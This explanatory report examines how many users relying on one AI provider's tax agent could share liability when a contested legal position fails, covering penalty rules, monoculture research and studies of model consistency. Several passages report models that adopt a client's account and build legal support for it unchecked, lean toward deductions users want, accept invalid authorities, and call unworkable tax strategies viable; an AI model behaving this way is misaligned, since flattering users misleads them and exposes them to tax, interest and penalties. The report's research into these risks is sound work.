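# Shared legal exposure when many users rely on one AI provider's reading of the law

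## What changes when many users share one legal reading

Correlated legal exposure is the risk that many people become liable together because they all acted on the same reading of the law. It can arise wherever many people get their legal answers from one source, such as an accountant's template, a tax program or an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, like filing a return or drafting a contract. The provider is the company whose model or software supplies the legal reading.

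Suppose a million people have one provider's agent prepare their American tax returns. The wording of one deduction may or may not cover an expense that all of them have. The agent concludes that it does and claims the deduction on every return, which saves each user $500. Two years later a court holds that the deduction does not cover the expense. Each user now owes $500 plus interest, and together they owe half a billion dollars before interest. Few of them will have known that the deduction was in doubt.

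The agent took a contested legal position, which is a reading of the law that a person acts on although informed lawyers disagree about it and no final ruling has settled it. It was also a shared position, because a million people took it through the same agent. The court's decision is an adverse ruling, a term that also covers regulators' decisions. When the tax authority then recalculates what each user owes, it makes a reassessment.

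A provider often can't avoid shared exposure by having its agent claim only what is certain, because complying with the law involves judgment calls. Morse (2019) points out in *Government-to-Robot Enforcement* that this is true even of how an employer should count the minutes when an hourly worker arrives early or leaves late. An agent that gave up every doubtful claim would also cost its users money, because some doubtful claims are good ones. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a proposal to design AI agents to obey the law, would still sometimes allow an agent to take an action that it judges may be illegal. The proposal mainly concerns government agents, but the case for tolerating some legal risk is surely easier to make for a $500 deduction.

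### What the ruling does and what the provider does

A court ruling on a legal position affects everyone who took that position, whoever advised them. The U.S. Supreme Court stated the principle in *Rivers v. Roadway Express, Inc.* (1994). Roadway had dismissed two garage mechanics in 1986, and they sued under a civil rights statute that, according to Justice Blackmun's dissent, lawyers then widely understood to cover dismissals. While their claim was pending, the Court adopted a narrower reading of the statute in another case. The majority in *Rivers* said this was not a change in the law, because when the Court construes a statute, it explains what the statute "has meant continuously since the date when it became law". On that view, everyone who had acted on the common reading had been wrong from the start.

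The principle also applies in tax disputes. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation*, a case about tax refunds, the U.S. Supreme Court held that when it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, that rule has full retroactive effect in every other case still open on direct review. Cases that have ended are not reopened, and a tax authority cannot reassess a return once the limitation period has run out. A federal court of appeals binds only the courts of its own region, so for some years users in one state may lose a deduction that users in another state keep. The example of the million returns assumes a ruling that settles the matter for all of them.

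It also does not help that many people relied on the reading. In a footnote to *Rivers*, the Supreme Court recalled an 1862 land case in which Justice Grier, dissenting, objected that the decision would strip about a thousand landowners of their land. They had bought and improved it under a grant that, by his account, everyone in its country of origin had accepted as valid.

The provider therefore changes how many people took the position in the first place, but it does not extend the reach of a ruling. Morse calls this centralisation, meaning that a programmer writes one piece of code that produces legal decisions for many individuals at once. Her example is timekeeping software that does not count two fifteen-minute breaks a day, even though employees work through them. At $10 an hour and 200 working days a year, each employee loses $1,000. If the same flaw affected 10 million hourly workers,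 the underpayment would come to $10 billion a year, but under the present enforcement system employees or the government would pursue it one employer at a time. The figures are hypothetical, and Morse assumes for the sake of argument that the software breaks the law, though the case is harder when nobody yet knows whether it does.

Unlike a timekeeping program, which applies the same preset rule for every customer, an AI agent works out its answer anew for each user. Two people with the same expense could in principle get different answers from the same model, although the shared training and the provider's shared instructions make the answers more alike. Uniformity is therefore a matter of degree with AI, and the calculation that follows assumes the extreme case, in which every user gets the same answer.

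### The arithmetic of a shared position

Suppose the same million users each have $500 at stake, and there is a 40% chance that the courts will reject the position. Suppose also that 40% of competent advisers would claim the deduction and 60% would leave it out.

If the users consult many different advisers, about 400,000 of them claim the deduction. There is a 40% chance that the courts reject the position, in which case those 400,000 people owe a total of $200 million. If all the users instead rely on one provider, it makes a single choice for everybody, with a 40% chance that its agent claims the deduction and a 60% chance that it doesn't. A loss now occurs only if the agent claims the deduction and the courts reject it, which has a 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, chance of happening. The loss is then $500 million.

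| | Many varied advisers | One provider |
|---|---|---|
| Users who claim | 400,000 | 1,000,000 or none |
| Chance of a loss | 40% | 16% |
| Size of the loss if it comes | $200 million | $500 million |
| Expected loss | $80 million | $80 million |

When all users rely on one provider, the expected loss is the same as under varied advisers, but the worst case is two and a half times as large. Each user has a 16% chance of having to repay $500 either way. A year without any loss is more likely with one provider (84% against 60%). Under varied advisers, the losses of any two users already have a correlation of about 0.29, since one ruling decides the matter for both, but with one provider the correlation is 1, so either all users lose or none do.

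Let *n* be the number of users, *s* the saving for each, *p* the chance that the courts reject the position and *q* the share of advisers who would take it. With varied advice, users lose a total of *nqs* with probability *p*. With a single provider, they lose *ns* with probability *pq*. The expected loss is *npqs* in both cases, but the worst case is larger by a factor of 1/*q* with a single provider. This increase is small if the provider adopts the profession's standard view and large if its agent takes a minority view for all its users. If 80% of advisers would have claimed the deduction, a single provider makes the worst case a quarter larger, and if only 10% would have, it makes the worst case ten times as large.

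Several assumptions hold this up, and some of them are generous.

- The chance that the provider adopts the position has nothing to do with the chance that the courts reject it. A provider with better legal judgment than the average adviser would do better than this. If only 25% of the positions that it adopts fail, the chance of the $500 million loss falls to 10% and the expected loss to $50 million. The worst case stays where it was.
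- The varied advisers decide independently of one another. Human advisers read the same newsletters, so real advice is less varied than the model supposes.
- There is one provider or there are very many advisers. With five equal providers that choose independently, all five adopt a losing position only about 0.4% of the time. If rival models tend to give the same legal answer, however, five providers behave more like one.
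- The tax authority finds and reassesses every claim, and the users' numbers do not influence the court.

The model's losses also include repaying money that, strictly, the users never owned. Someone who claims $500 and later repays it is worse off than someone who never claimed it only by the interest and any costs. That may be little comfort to a household that has spent the money, but it affects the size of the harm. The lasting damage from a lost position is interest, professional fees, the trouble of correcting the return and, in some cases, a penalty.

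A single user has little reason to mind a larger worst case if the average is unchanged. It matters more to those who must deal with all the claims together, such as a tax authority with a million reassessments to issue or a provider that has promised to compensate its users in full. Such a provider could set money aside for errors that affect a few users at a time, but it cannot spread the cost of one ruling across its customers when the ruling affects all of them.

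### When a lost position brings a penalty

An adverse ruling almost automatically results in tax and interest, because the tax was due under the law as the court now understands it and interest compensates the government for the delay. A penalty requires more than an adverse ruling.

The main American penalty for mistakes on a tax return is the accuracy-related penalty. Section 6662 of the U.S. tax code, *Imposition of accuracy-related penalty on underpayments*, sets it at 20% of the part of the underpaid tax to which it applies. That is $100 on a $500 underpayment, or $100 million on top of the tax if it applied to all million users. The section lists ten grounds for the penalty. The two that matter most for an ordinary deduction are a substantial understatement of income tax, and negligence or disregard of the rules. If both apply to the same dollars, the taxpayer pays the 20% only once.

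Whether either ground applies depends largely on how well the law supported the position. American tax rules sort legal support into grades, and for present purposes the ladder runs as follows:

- **Merely arguable.** A position for which a lawyer could make some case, but which falls short of a reasonable basis.
- **Reasonable basis.** The Code of Federal Regulations' *Negligence or disregard of rules or regulations* (2011) describes this as a relatively high standard, significantly higher than "not frivolous". A position generally meets it if it rests reasonably on one or more recognised authorities, such as statutes, regulations, court cases and official rulings.
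- **Substantial authority.** The authorities in favour must carry substantial weight in relation to those against.
- **More likely than not.** The position has a better than 50% chance of being upheld.

Only the top grade has a percentage. The current regulation, eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, places substantial authority between the grades above and below it and otherwise relies on weighing the sources.

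An individual's understatement is substantial only if the tax shown on the return falls short of the correct tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. (A special rule applies to people who claim a particular deduction for business income.) A $500 deduction can never cross that threshold by itself, but it can help push a return over it. For example, a user who has understated tax by $4,700 for other reasons reaches $5,200 once the deduction is disallowed.

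Even then, an item supported by substantial authority doesn't count toward the understatement. The regulation gives the example of a taxpayer who reported tax of $2,734 but should have reported $12,339, a gap of $9,605. One of the errors had substantial authority behind it, so that item counts as correctly reported, and the understatement falls to $8,163. This is still above $5,000, so the penalty ground still applies, but only to the $8,163.

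The eCFR rule looks at the law on the day the taxpayer filed the return or on the last day of the tax year, so a later adverse ruling does not remove the protection. Two opposed positions can both have substantial authority. The odds of an audit and the taxpayer's own belief are irrelevant. Tax professionals' opinions do not count as authority, although the statutes and cases behind them may. An AI model's conclusion probably counts for no more, and a million returns making the same claim probably add no weight. The provider's users will therefore also tend to all have this protection or all lack it, except where their facts differ or where a court of appeals has already ruled in favour of the people in its region.

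The position in the worked example has a 40% chance of rejection and so a 60% chance of success, which puts it on the top rung of the ladder. If that estimate was sound, a user who loses owes tax and interest, but the deduction doesn't count toward a substantial understatement. Penalties for substantial understatement become a real possibility with weaker positions, which an agent might take because it has overrated the case for them.

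Negligence has no minimum amount, so a claim too small to fall under the first ground can still be negligent. Negligence includes any failure to make a reasonable attempt to comply with the tax laws or to take ordinary care in preparing a return. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, one strong sign of negligence is failing to check a deduction that a prudent person would find "too good to be true". A position with a reasonable basis is not negligent. Disclosing a position to the tax authority can keep an item out of a substantial understatement, but it does not avoid a negligence penalty, according to the overview in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

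The reasonable-basis defence may not protect people who leave the law to someone or something else. In *Wells Fargo & Company v. United States* (2020), the Eighth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, considered a bank that had claimed about $70 million in foreign tax credits through an elaborate transaction with Barclays. The accounting firm KPMG had promoted the transaction to the bank as a prepackaged tax strategy, and several other banks had entered into materially similar ones. Wells Fargo argued that the authorities supported its position and that it made no difference whether the bank had looked at them. The court disagreed, holding that a taxpayer must have known of the authorities and actually relied on them to base a position on them. It quoted the trial judge's comparison with someone who claims to base an opinion of a restaurant on a guidebook he has never opened.

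A strict reading of this holding is a problem for the user of an AI agent, who may have read no law at all. The agent may have consulted every relevant case, but the court did not have to decide whether research by software counts as the taxpayer's own. The holding is also open to dispute. A district court in Connecticut had earlier rejected the government's view, and Judge Grasz dissented because the regulation states an objective test. A good legal argument would protect every user under his reading, but under the majority's it might protect only those who can show that they relied on it.

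A last defence on either ground is to show reasonable cause and good faith, in which case no accuracy-related penalty applies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reasonable cause and good faith exception to section 6662 penalties* (2014), this depends on the facts of each case. A separate body of decisions addresses whether reliance on tax software is enough. One ruling can therefore settle the tax for a million people, while the penalty for negligence may still depend on what each of them knew, asked and told the agent.

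### The monoculture argument

Concern about many decisions resting on one system is called monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that a single disease can destroy. The best-known formal treatment for algorithms is Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). As they acknowledge, the comparison was already common in computer security, and the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale had applied it to methods of credit assessment that failed together when the economy worsened. Kleinberg and Raghavan added a proof that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

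In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a ranking from a single vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, they have the same list, and the firm that goes second hires the second candidate on it.

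The result needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings π and σ have different top choices, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its own second choice, or E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0. The firm that hires second would therefore rather have an independent ranking than a copy of its rival's. The second condition is that a firm does better when its rival hires first from a less accurate ranking, because that rival more often leaves the best candidate available.

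If an algorithm starts out no better than the human evaluators and improves step by step, at some point a firm whose rival uses it will earn the same with the algorithm as with its own evaluator. But by the second condition, the firm would earn more with its own evaluator if its rival also used a human. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, so both sensibly adopt it and end up worse off, just as a new road can slow everyone's journey.

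Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, applies the whole argument to law. He argues that if many legal institutions converge on one system for evaluating cases or guiding sentencing, the system becomes vulnerable to correlated failures, and the overall quality of decisions may fall even though the system is more accurate than its alternatives. He reasons by analogy and has no measurements to support the claim.

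The analogy only partly fits users who share a tax position. Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms compete for the same candidates, and the paradox depends on that competition. Taxpayers who claim the same deduction do not compete for it, so the expected loss in the worked example stays at $80 million under either arrangement, and a provider with better judgment would lower it. The older and simpler worry about a common failure still applies, with an adverse ruling in place of the crop disease.

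Even in hiring, the size of the harm is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on how much welfare a hiring market with shared advice can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. It leaves other models of monoculture open. A bound on total welfare would in any case do little to reassure users who share a legal position, because their problem is how large the loss is on the one occasion it occurs.

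## How often AI models give the same legal answer

The example of the million tax returns assumed that one provider's agent gives every user the same answer. Tests of AI models only partly support this assumption. On a contested question, the same model can give opposite answers to two people, or to one person who asks twice. But models from different companies often agree, so a user who switches providers may still end up with the same position.

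### Repeated runs of one model

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) comes closest to directly testing how often AI models give the same legal answer. The researchers took 500 U.S. federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, which suggests that competent lawyers could disagree about the outcome. They used OpenAI's model o1 to condense each case into the facts and the best arguments for each side, with the names changed. For each case, they then asked three models which party should win, repeating the question in identical words 20 times with each model. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, to zero.

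Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, at its fixed temperature of 1.0, and it gave both answers on 14. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in either. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

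Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on almost nine in ten contested questions, and even Gemini 1.5 did so on about half. But 20 runs can miss a rare answer. If a model gives the minority answer 1% of the time, all 20 runs will agree about 82% of the time, yet among a million users, about 10,000 would get the minority answer.

In the worked example, the worst case is smaller if the model's answer varies between runs. If the agent claims the deduction in 14 of 20 runs, about 700,000 of the million users claim it, and an adverse ruling costs them $350 million instead of $500 million. A group of human advisers would produce roughly the same result if 70% of them favoured the claim, except that with the model, it is random which users make the claim.

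Other legal work varies between runs too. *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 study of software that picks out the legal issues in court judgments, reports that two runs under identical settings divided only 30 of 50 judgments into the same issues. Models are more consistent on simpler grading tasks outside the law. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found at least 95.5% agreement across five runs at a temperature of zero, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found 86% consistency at a temperature of 1.0. Newer models still vary between runs. The vendor micro1 reports from its own test of complete tax returns that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scores well on single runs but is less reproducible because its results depend on its early steps.

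### Different users of one model

Users describe their affairs in their own words, and many have a history of earlier conversations with the model. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether these differences affect a model's answers. They placed each of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots before a new question, and recorded how likely the model was to answer yes or no. The questions covered areas such as legal rights and eligibility for government benefits, and the researchers wrote them so that the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

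Both models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, shifted their answers with the user's ethnicity and gender in every area, and in some areas on more than half the questions. A shift in probability does not necessarily turn a yes into a no, and the conversations may have differed in subject as well as style. The researchers also selected the legal questions on which each model was least certain, so the result applies better to contested positions than to legal questions in general.

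Answers can also vary with what users hope to hear. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in simulated legal consultations, found that models can adopt the client's account of a dispute and build legal support for it without checking it. Someone who writes "I know I can deduct this" may therefore get a different answer from someone who asks whether the deduction is allowed. But the same tendency could make users' positions more alike. Most taxpayers would like to owe less, so an agent that leans towards what its users want would tend to claim deductions for nearly all of them, including where the legal support is weak.

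A provider can't find out how its agent treats different users just by asking it the same question repeatedly. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which studies models as graders, shows that repeated calls and reworded prompts test different kinds of stability, and that a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

No published study appears to have tested a model on one contested legal question across many runs, wordings and user profiles together. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme kept the wording fixed. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 split appeals from three countries and varied how well each side argued, but their models acted as judges of a dispute between two parties. Kearney and colleagues varied the user profile but asked questions meant to have settled answers.

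### Models from different companies

The largest study of whether different models make the same mistakes is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used three sets of data:

- the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models;
- the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University;
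- the ratings that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would choose the same one a third of the time. On average, the pairs chose the same one 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

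Models were more likely to agree on their errors if they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this carries over to law, competition between good providers will produce less variety in legal positions than the number of providers would suggest.

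In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) dispute how much such figures prove. They argue that agreement can be called excessive only relative to a baseline, meaning an assumption about how often independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues, who included Nikhil Garg, assumed that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers, but some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

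Suppose a tax question has three wrong answers, one of which is last year's limit on a deduction. Two independent models each choose that answer 70% of the time when they are wrong, and each of the other two 15% of the time. When both models are wrong, they will give the same answer 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). Compared with a baseline of one third, which treats the three wrong answers as equally likely, the models look closely linked even though they are independent. A baseline that accounts for how often models choose last year's limit avoids this error.

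But both models may be prone to giving last year's limit only because they were trained on the same outdated web pages. In that case their errors really are linked, and the more generous baseline hides the link.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right as Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*), where *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* reflects how easy the item is, *aᵢ* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Most of the excess agreement shrank once they allowed items to differ in difficulty, and some became slightly negative.

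They then applied the same method to OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their design and training. The correlation almost disappeared, because the method estimated each question's difficulty from these models alone and so treated their shared mistakes as a sign of hard questions. When the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. The data do not show whether the models make the same mistakes because they are similar or because the questions are hard.

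The reason several models give the same wrong answer matters to users mainly because it affects whether they could have avoided the loss by asking a human adviser. An adviser might well have made the same mistake if the question was simply hard, but might not have if the models shared a flaw.

### Comparing models with human experts

The natural baseline for a shared legal position is the group of varied human advisers in the worked example. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. They had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same official grading rules.

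The rules do not specify the mark for an answer that reaches the right conclusion but leaves out the decisive section of the code. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, three fell in between, and one came close to the stricter reading but did not apply it consistently. The 22 models in or near the majority's range included some from every company, size and price level in the test.

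This is probably the best evidence that models from different companies give the same reading when a legal text doesn't address a question. But it comes from a few answers to one exam question, and three examiners are too few to show how Thai examiners in general would split. If two-thirds of human advisers favoured a position and nearly all models took it, the worst case would be about one and a half times as large as with varied human advice.

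Agreement was also high on the split American appeals. Pairs of models gave the same answer 70% to 79% of the time, while each model agreed with the actual court only 46% to 54% of the time. Two models guessing at random would agree about half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training may have led the models to answer alike, or that o1's summaries may have favoured one side in each case. Of these two causes, only similar training would affect users who describe their own affairs, because they would not be relying on o1's summaries.

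Outside law, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research that didn't use the same questions.

### Tests on tax and statutory questions

Most tests of tax skill use questions with known answers, so they measure mistakes about settled law rather than positions on contested law. They still show whether models tend to make the same errors or different ones. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave four models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple federal returns. The researchers work for Column Tax, a tax software company with a commercial interest in the result. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* has models research corporate tax questions. *TaxLab*,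 from Columbia University's DAPLab, has models complete individual returns and ask a simulated taxpayer for missing facts. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 questions of Indian contract law, ten of them about recently changed rules.

| Tester | Date | Task | Best model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bock and colleagues | July 2025 | 51 federal returns | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.65% of returns wrong |
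| John and colleagues | Early 2026 | 10 questions on changed Indian law | GPT-5.2 | 30% wrong |
| Vals AI | September 2026 | 193 corporate tax questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.78% of answers missed a required point |
| DAPLab | Late 2026 | 55 individual returns for 2025 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.0% had an error in a key field |

Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and all four models that Bock and colleagues tested. The figures come from different tasks and do not form a trend. Some of the measures are strict. In the DAPLab test, Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome of the return right 81.8% of the time. On Vals AI's *TaxEval v2*, a simpler test of tax questions that is now archived, Muse Spark 1.2 had the best score on 1 September 2026, at 80.38%.

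Some errors recur across tax returns. In 15% to 20% of Bock and colleagues' cases, models calculated the tax from the rate for each income bracket, although the official instructions require a lookup table for incomes below $100,000. On a taxable income of $26,000, this gave one model a tax of $2,789 instead of $2,792. The difference is small, but a larger error could recur in the same way.

DAPLab found that stronger models make fewer errors but concentrate them on fewer issues. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical expenses was 5.2 times its average, while weaker models made errors across a wider range of issues. Users of a stronger model may therefore face fewer mistakes overall but share more of those that remain.

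Different AI models can omit the same point from a legal answer. Vals AI published a question about how New York and California treat a tax credit that a business passes on to its partners. Twelve of 18 models scored zero, and 11 of these missed the same required point, about partners who receive credits from more than one business. The question did not mention such partners, so a demanding marking scheme may explain part of the overlap.

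The Indian test also covered whether a 2018 amendment that made it easier to force a party to perform a contract applies to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024, which left the matter uncertain. John and colleagues argue that a reliable system would flag this uncertainty. Across all 60 questions, 6.7% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.0% of Perplexity's and 31.7% of Meta AI's were wrong despite a self-rated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The researchers had demanded a definite verdict, which may have raised the confidence ratings.

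### What makes answers more or less alike

A fixed rules engine produces the most uniform answers. It is ordinary software that applies the same coded rules to every return, so identical facts always give the same result. Bock and colleagues say that companies have built only about a dozen American tax engines, and that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the U.S. tax authority, has none of its own to check them against. They recommend such engines to fix AI models' unreliability. But the engines would also remove the variation between a model's runs, so if a coded rule rests on a contested reading of the law, every user with the relevant facts would adopt that reading.

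A shared system prompt, the instructions a provider places before every user's conversation, can also lead many users to the same legal answer. Its wording can decide how much legal support the agent requires before it claims something. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) show how much such wording can matter in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*. They gave models 36 known tax-avoidance strategies and asked either whether it was "viable" that each met its goals, which they equate with the reasonable-basis standard, or whether it was "correct". Without an expert's analysis to guide it, OpenAI's o3 accepted 35 strategies as viable and 26 as correct. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 35 and 22, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 34 and 31.

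The researchers then altered each strategy so it could not work. None of these three models called any altered strategy "correct", but they still called between 12 and 20 of the 36 "viable". Newer models have replaced these 2025 ones, but a current provider could face the same choice of wording, and one phrase in its system prompt would set the standard for all its users.

Agents that look up the law may also rely on the same sources. In CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, the tax professor Caroline Bruckner warns that the IRS website has a lot of outdated material that a model may present as current. Julie Siegel, a former Treasury official, adds that an IRS form headed "No tax on overtime" could lead a model to wrongly exempt all overtime pay.

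Models may not catch such problems themselves. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) describes models that accept invalid legal authorities they are given. Accuracy on one legal test set fell from 35.7% to 14.8% as the share of corrupted material rose, and larger models were misled more easily than smaller ones. But good sources help. In DAPLab's test, access to IRS documents raised the share of tax returns that GPT-6 Astra completed perfectly by 7.3 percentage points.

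Two users in identical situations can get different legal answers from the same model because it picks its words partly by chance, a process called sampling. Different wording or a memory of earlier conversations can also change the answer. When users' facts differ in ways that change the right answer, an agent should treat them differently.

Sampling helps with only some errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors caused by randomness in a learning algorithm from errors caused by its data. Rerunning the algorithm on the same data can reduce the first kind, but if the data contain nothing on a point, every run may fail in the same way. Their proofs concern simple classifiers, but the same reasoning suggests that a chatbot will seldom depart from a reading that dominates its training data.

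Users of the same AI provider can get different legal answers before and after a model update. On Vals AI's corporate tax questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 57.67% and its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 66.77%, so the update must have changed many answers. If a provider replaces its model in March, people who file in April could get a different position from those who filed in February, although everyone who files after the change would still share the new one.

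### How many people use chatbots for taxes

About 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 tax returns, up from 11% a year earlier, according to Adobe polling reported by CBS News. The figures do not show how many people let a chatbot decide a doubtful legal point, or how those people are split among providers. They may count someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a form the same as someone whose AI agent completes the whole return, though the second person is far more likely to take a contested position without noticing.

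## Tax software and the users who relied on it

Tax software is the closest existing case to an AI agent that files returns for many people. A company such as Intuit, which makes TurboTax, writes its reading of the tax rules into a program once, and the program applies that reading to every customer whose facts match. In the December 2026 announcement of its new filing products, Intuit says it has helped Americans file more than 150 million returns for free over 14 years, an average of almost 11 million a year, not counting paying customers.

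### Errors repeated across thousands of returns

Ohlemacher (2013), in *Software glitch delays 660,000 tax refunds*, reported that 660,000 people who had claimed education tax credits would wait up to six weeks longer for their refunds. They had all filed between 14 and 22 February 2013, using software from H&R Block or one of a few other companies. According to NBC Washington (2013), the IRS had changed how filers must answer some yes-or-no questions on the form, and some H&R Block software had not been updated. The fault affected about one in ten of the returns that claimed these credits.

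Other errors changed the amount of tax calculated. MPR News (2013) reported in *State: TurboTax issues still unresolved* that Minnesota's revenue department had counted about a dozen faults in Intuit's software, including a miscalculated credit for married couples. About 14,000 returns contained errors, and the state advised people to stop using TurboTax until it was satisfied with the repairs. The Associated Press (2016) reported that as many as 36,000 people in Alabama had to amend their state returns because TurboTax had miscalculated some investment losses.

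In Oregon, TurboTax steered some users to the standard deduction, a fixed amount, when listing their actual expenses would have lowered their state tax. Jefferson Public Radio's *Some 12,000 Oregonians might be getting thousands of dollars in refunds* (2024) reports that an employee of the state revenue department discovered the mistake and that Intuit contacted more than 12,000 taxpayers. The department warned Intuit in early April, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Demands Intuit Help Oregonians Whose Use of TurboTax Misled Them* (2024). Intuit began writing to customers about a month later, as Rogoway (2024) reported in *TurboTax Promises Refunds to Oregon Filers Whose Returns It Bungled*. The company explained how to amend a return and promised to refund what customers had paid for the software.

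Software has also made mistakes in users' favour. ABA Journal's *TurboTax revises software after retired lawyer spots a glitch* reports that a retired lawyer found TurboTax had deducted his medical insurance premiums twice, which made his refund claim $600 too large. Intuit thought perhaps "several thousand" returns had the same error.

Nobody disputed the law in any of these incidents. They show how a single mistake spreads to every user with the relevant facts, but a contested legal position would be harder to correct. A company that finds a coding error fixes the program and tells users to amend their returns, whereas a company that believes in its reading of the law may keep applying it while the courts decide. Each filing season would then add more returns that are wrong if the courts reject that reading.

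As of December 2026, there is no documented case of a tax authority reassessing a large group of people because of one AI provider's reading of the law. This is weak evidence of safety, because many people have only just started using AI to file and authorities often examine returns years after they receive them. A return also doesn't show whether the taxpayer consulted a chatbot, so an authority could reject the same claim on thousands of returns without learning where it came from.

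### Blaming the software for a penalty

A taxpayer still owes the correct tax after a software error. The law taxes the person who earned the income, and that person signs the return under penalties of perjury. A software company can promise its customer money, but the customer remains liable to the IRS.

Taxpayers who blame software often accept the tax and dispute only the penalty. Procedurally Taxing's *Honest mistakes happen but a two million dollar difference in mortgage interest* describes a couple who typed in mortgage interest of $21,201.25. Their software ignored the decimal point and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125. The couple accepted the extra tax and contested only the 20% accuracy-related penalty, arguing that they had reasonable cause and had acted in good faith.

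Later judges keep quoting the U.S. Tax Court's *Michael G. Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000) on the defence that a taxpayer relied on software. Bunney had left a $64,054 gain on the sale of his home off his return and had deducted $11,000 for buying a horse. He conceded these and other errors, but argued that he should not pay a penalty because the tax form was complicated and he had used tax software. The court replied that such software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it" and upheld the penalty on the errors he had conceded.

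Bunney had also taken a contested legal position on his retirement accounts. He had withdrawn $125,000 from them after a divorce and paid $111,600 to his former wife. He argued that she owed the tax on half of the withdrawal because the spouses had owned the accounts jointly under California law. Under the federal statute, the rules for these accounts apply without regard to such state laws, and the court found the text clear. But no court had decided the point, and the IRS had once taken joint ownership into account in a private letter ruling, its written answer to one taxpayer. The court held that Bunney owed the tax but had a reasonable basis for his position, so the negligence penalty did not apply to that half.

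The regulation at the time accepted a position that was arguable but fairly unlikely to win. The later version sets a higher standard, although it accepts private letter rulings as authority. The opinion also does not address whether Bunney had read the IRS ruling that helped him. Under that approach, good legal support would protect every user of a program that took the position. The Eighth Circuit later held in *Wells Fargo* that taxpayers must actually have relied on the authorities, which would leave many of those users exposed.

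Two taxpayers who blamed TurboTax for their error lost in the U.S. Tax Court in *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012). Each had claimed an $8,000 credit for first-time homebuyers, which required them to have owned no home for three years. They had sold their previous home about six weeks too late to qualify. The court upheld penalties of $1,600 each because they had not shown what they typed into the program, what instructions it gave them, or any other evidence of a "programming flaw or instructional error". The judge thought it unlikely that TurboTax would give a result contrary to the tax code if a user followed its instructions properly.

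Good faith alone is not enough either. In *Lam* (2010), the U.S. Tax Court accepted that a couple had made honest mistakes in TurboTax, but found that they had not acted prudently because they had consulted neither a tax professional nor the IRS website.

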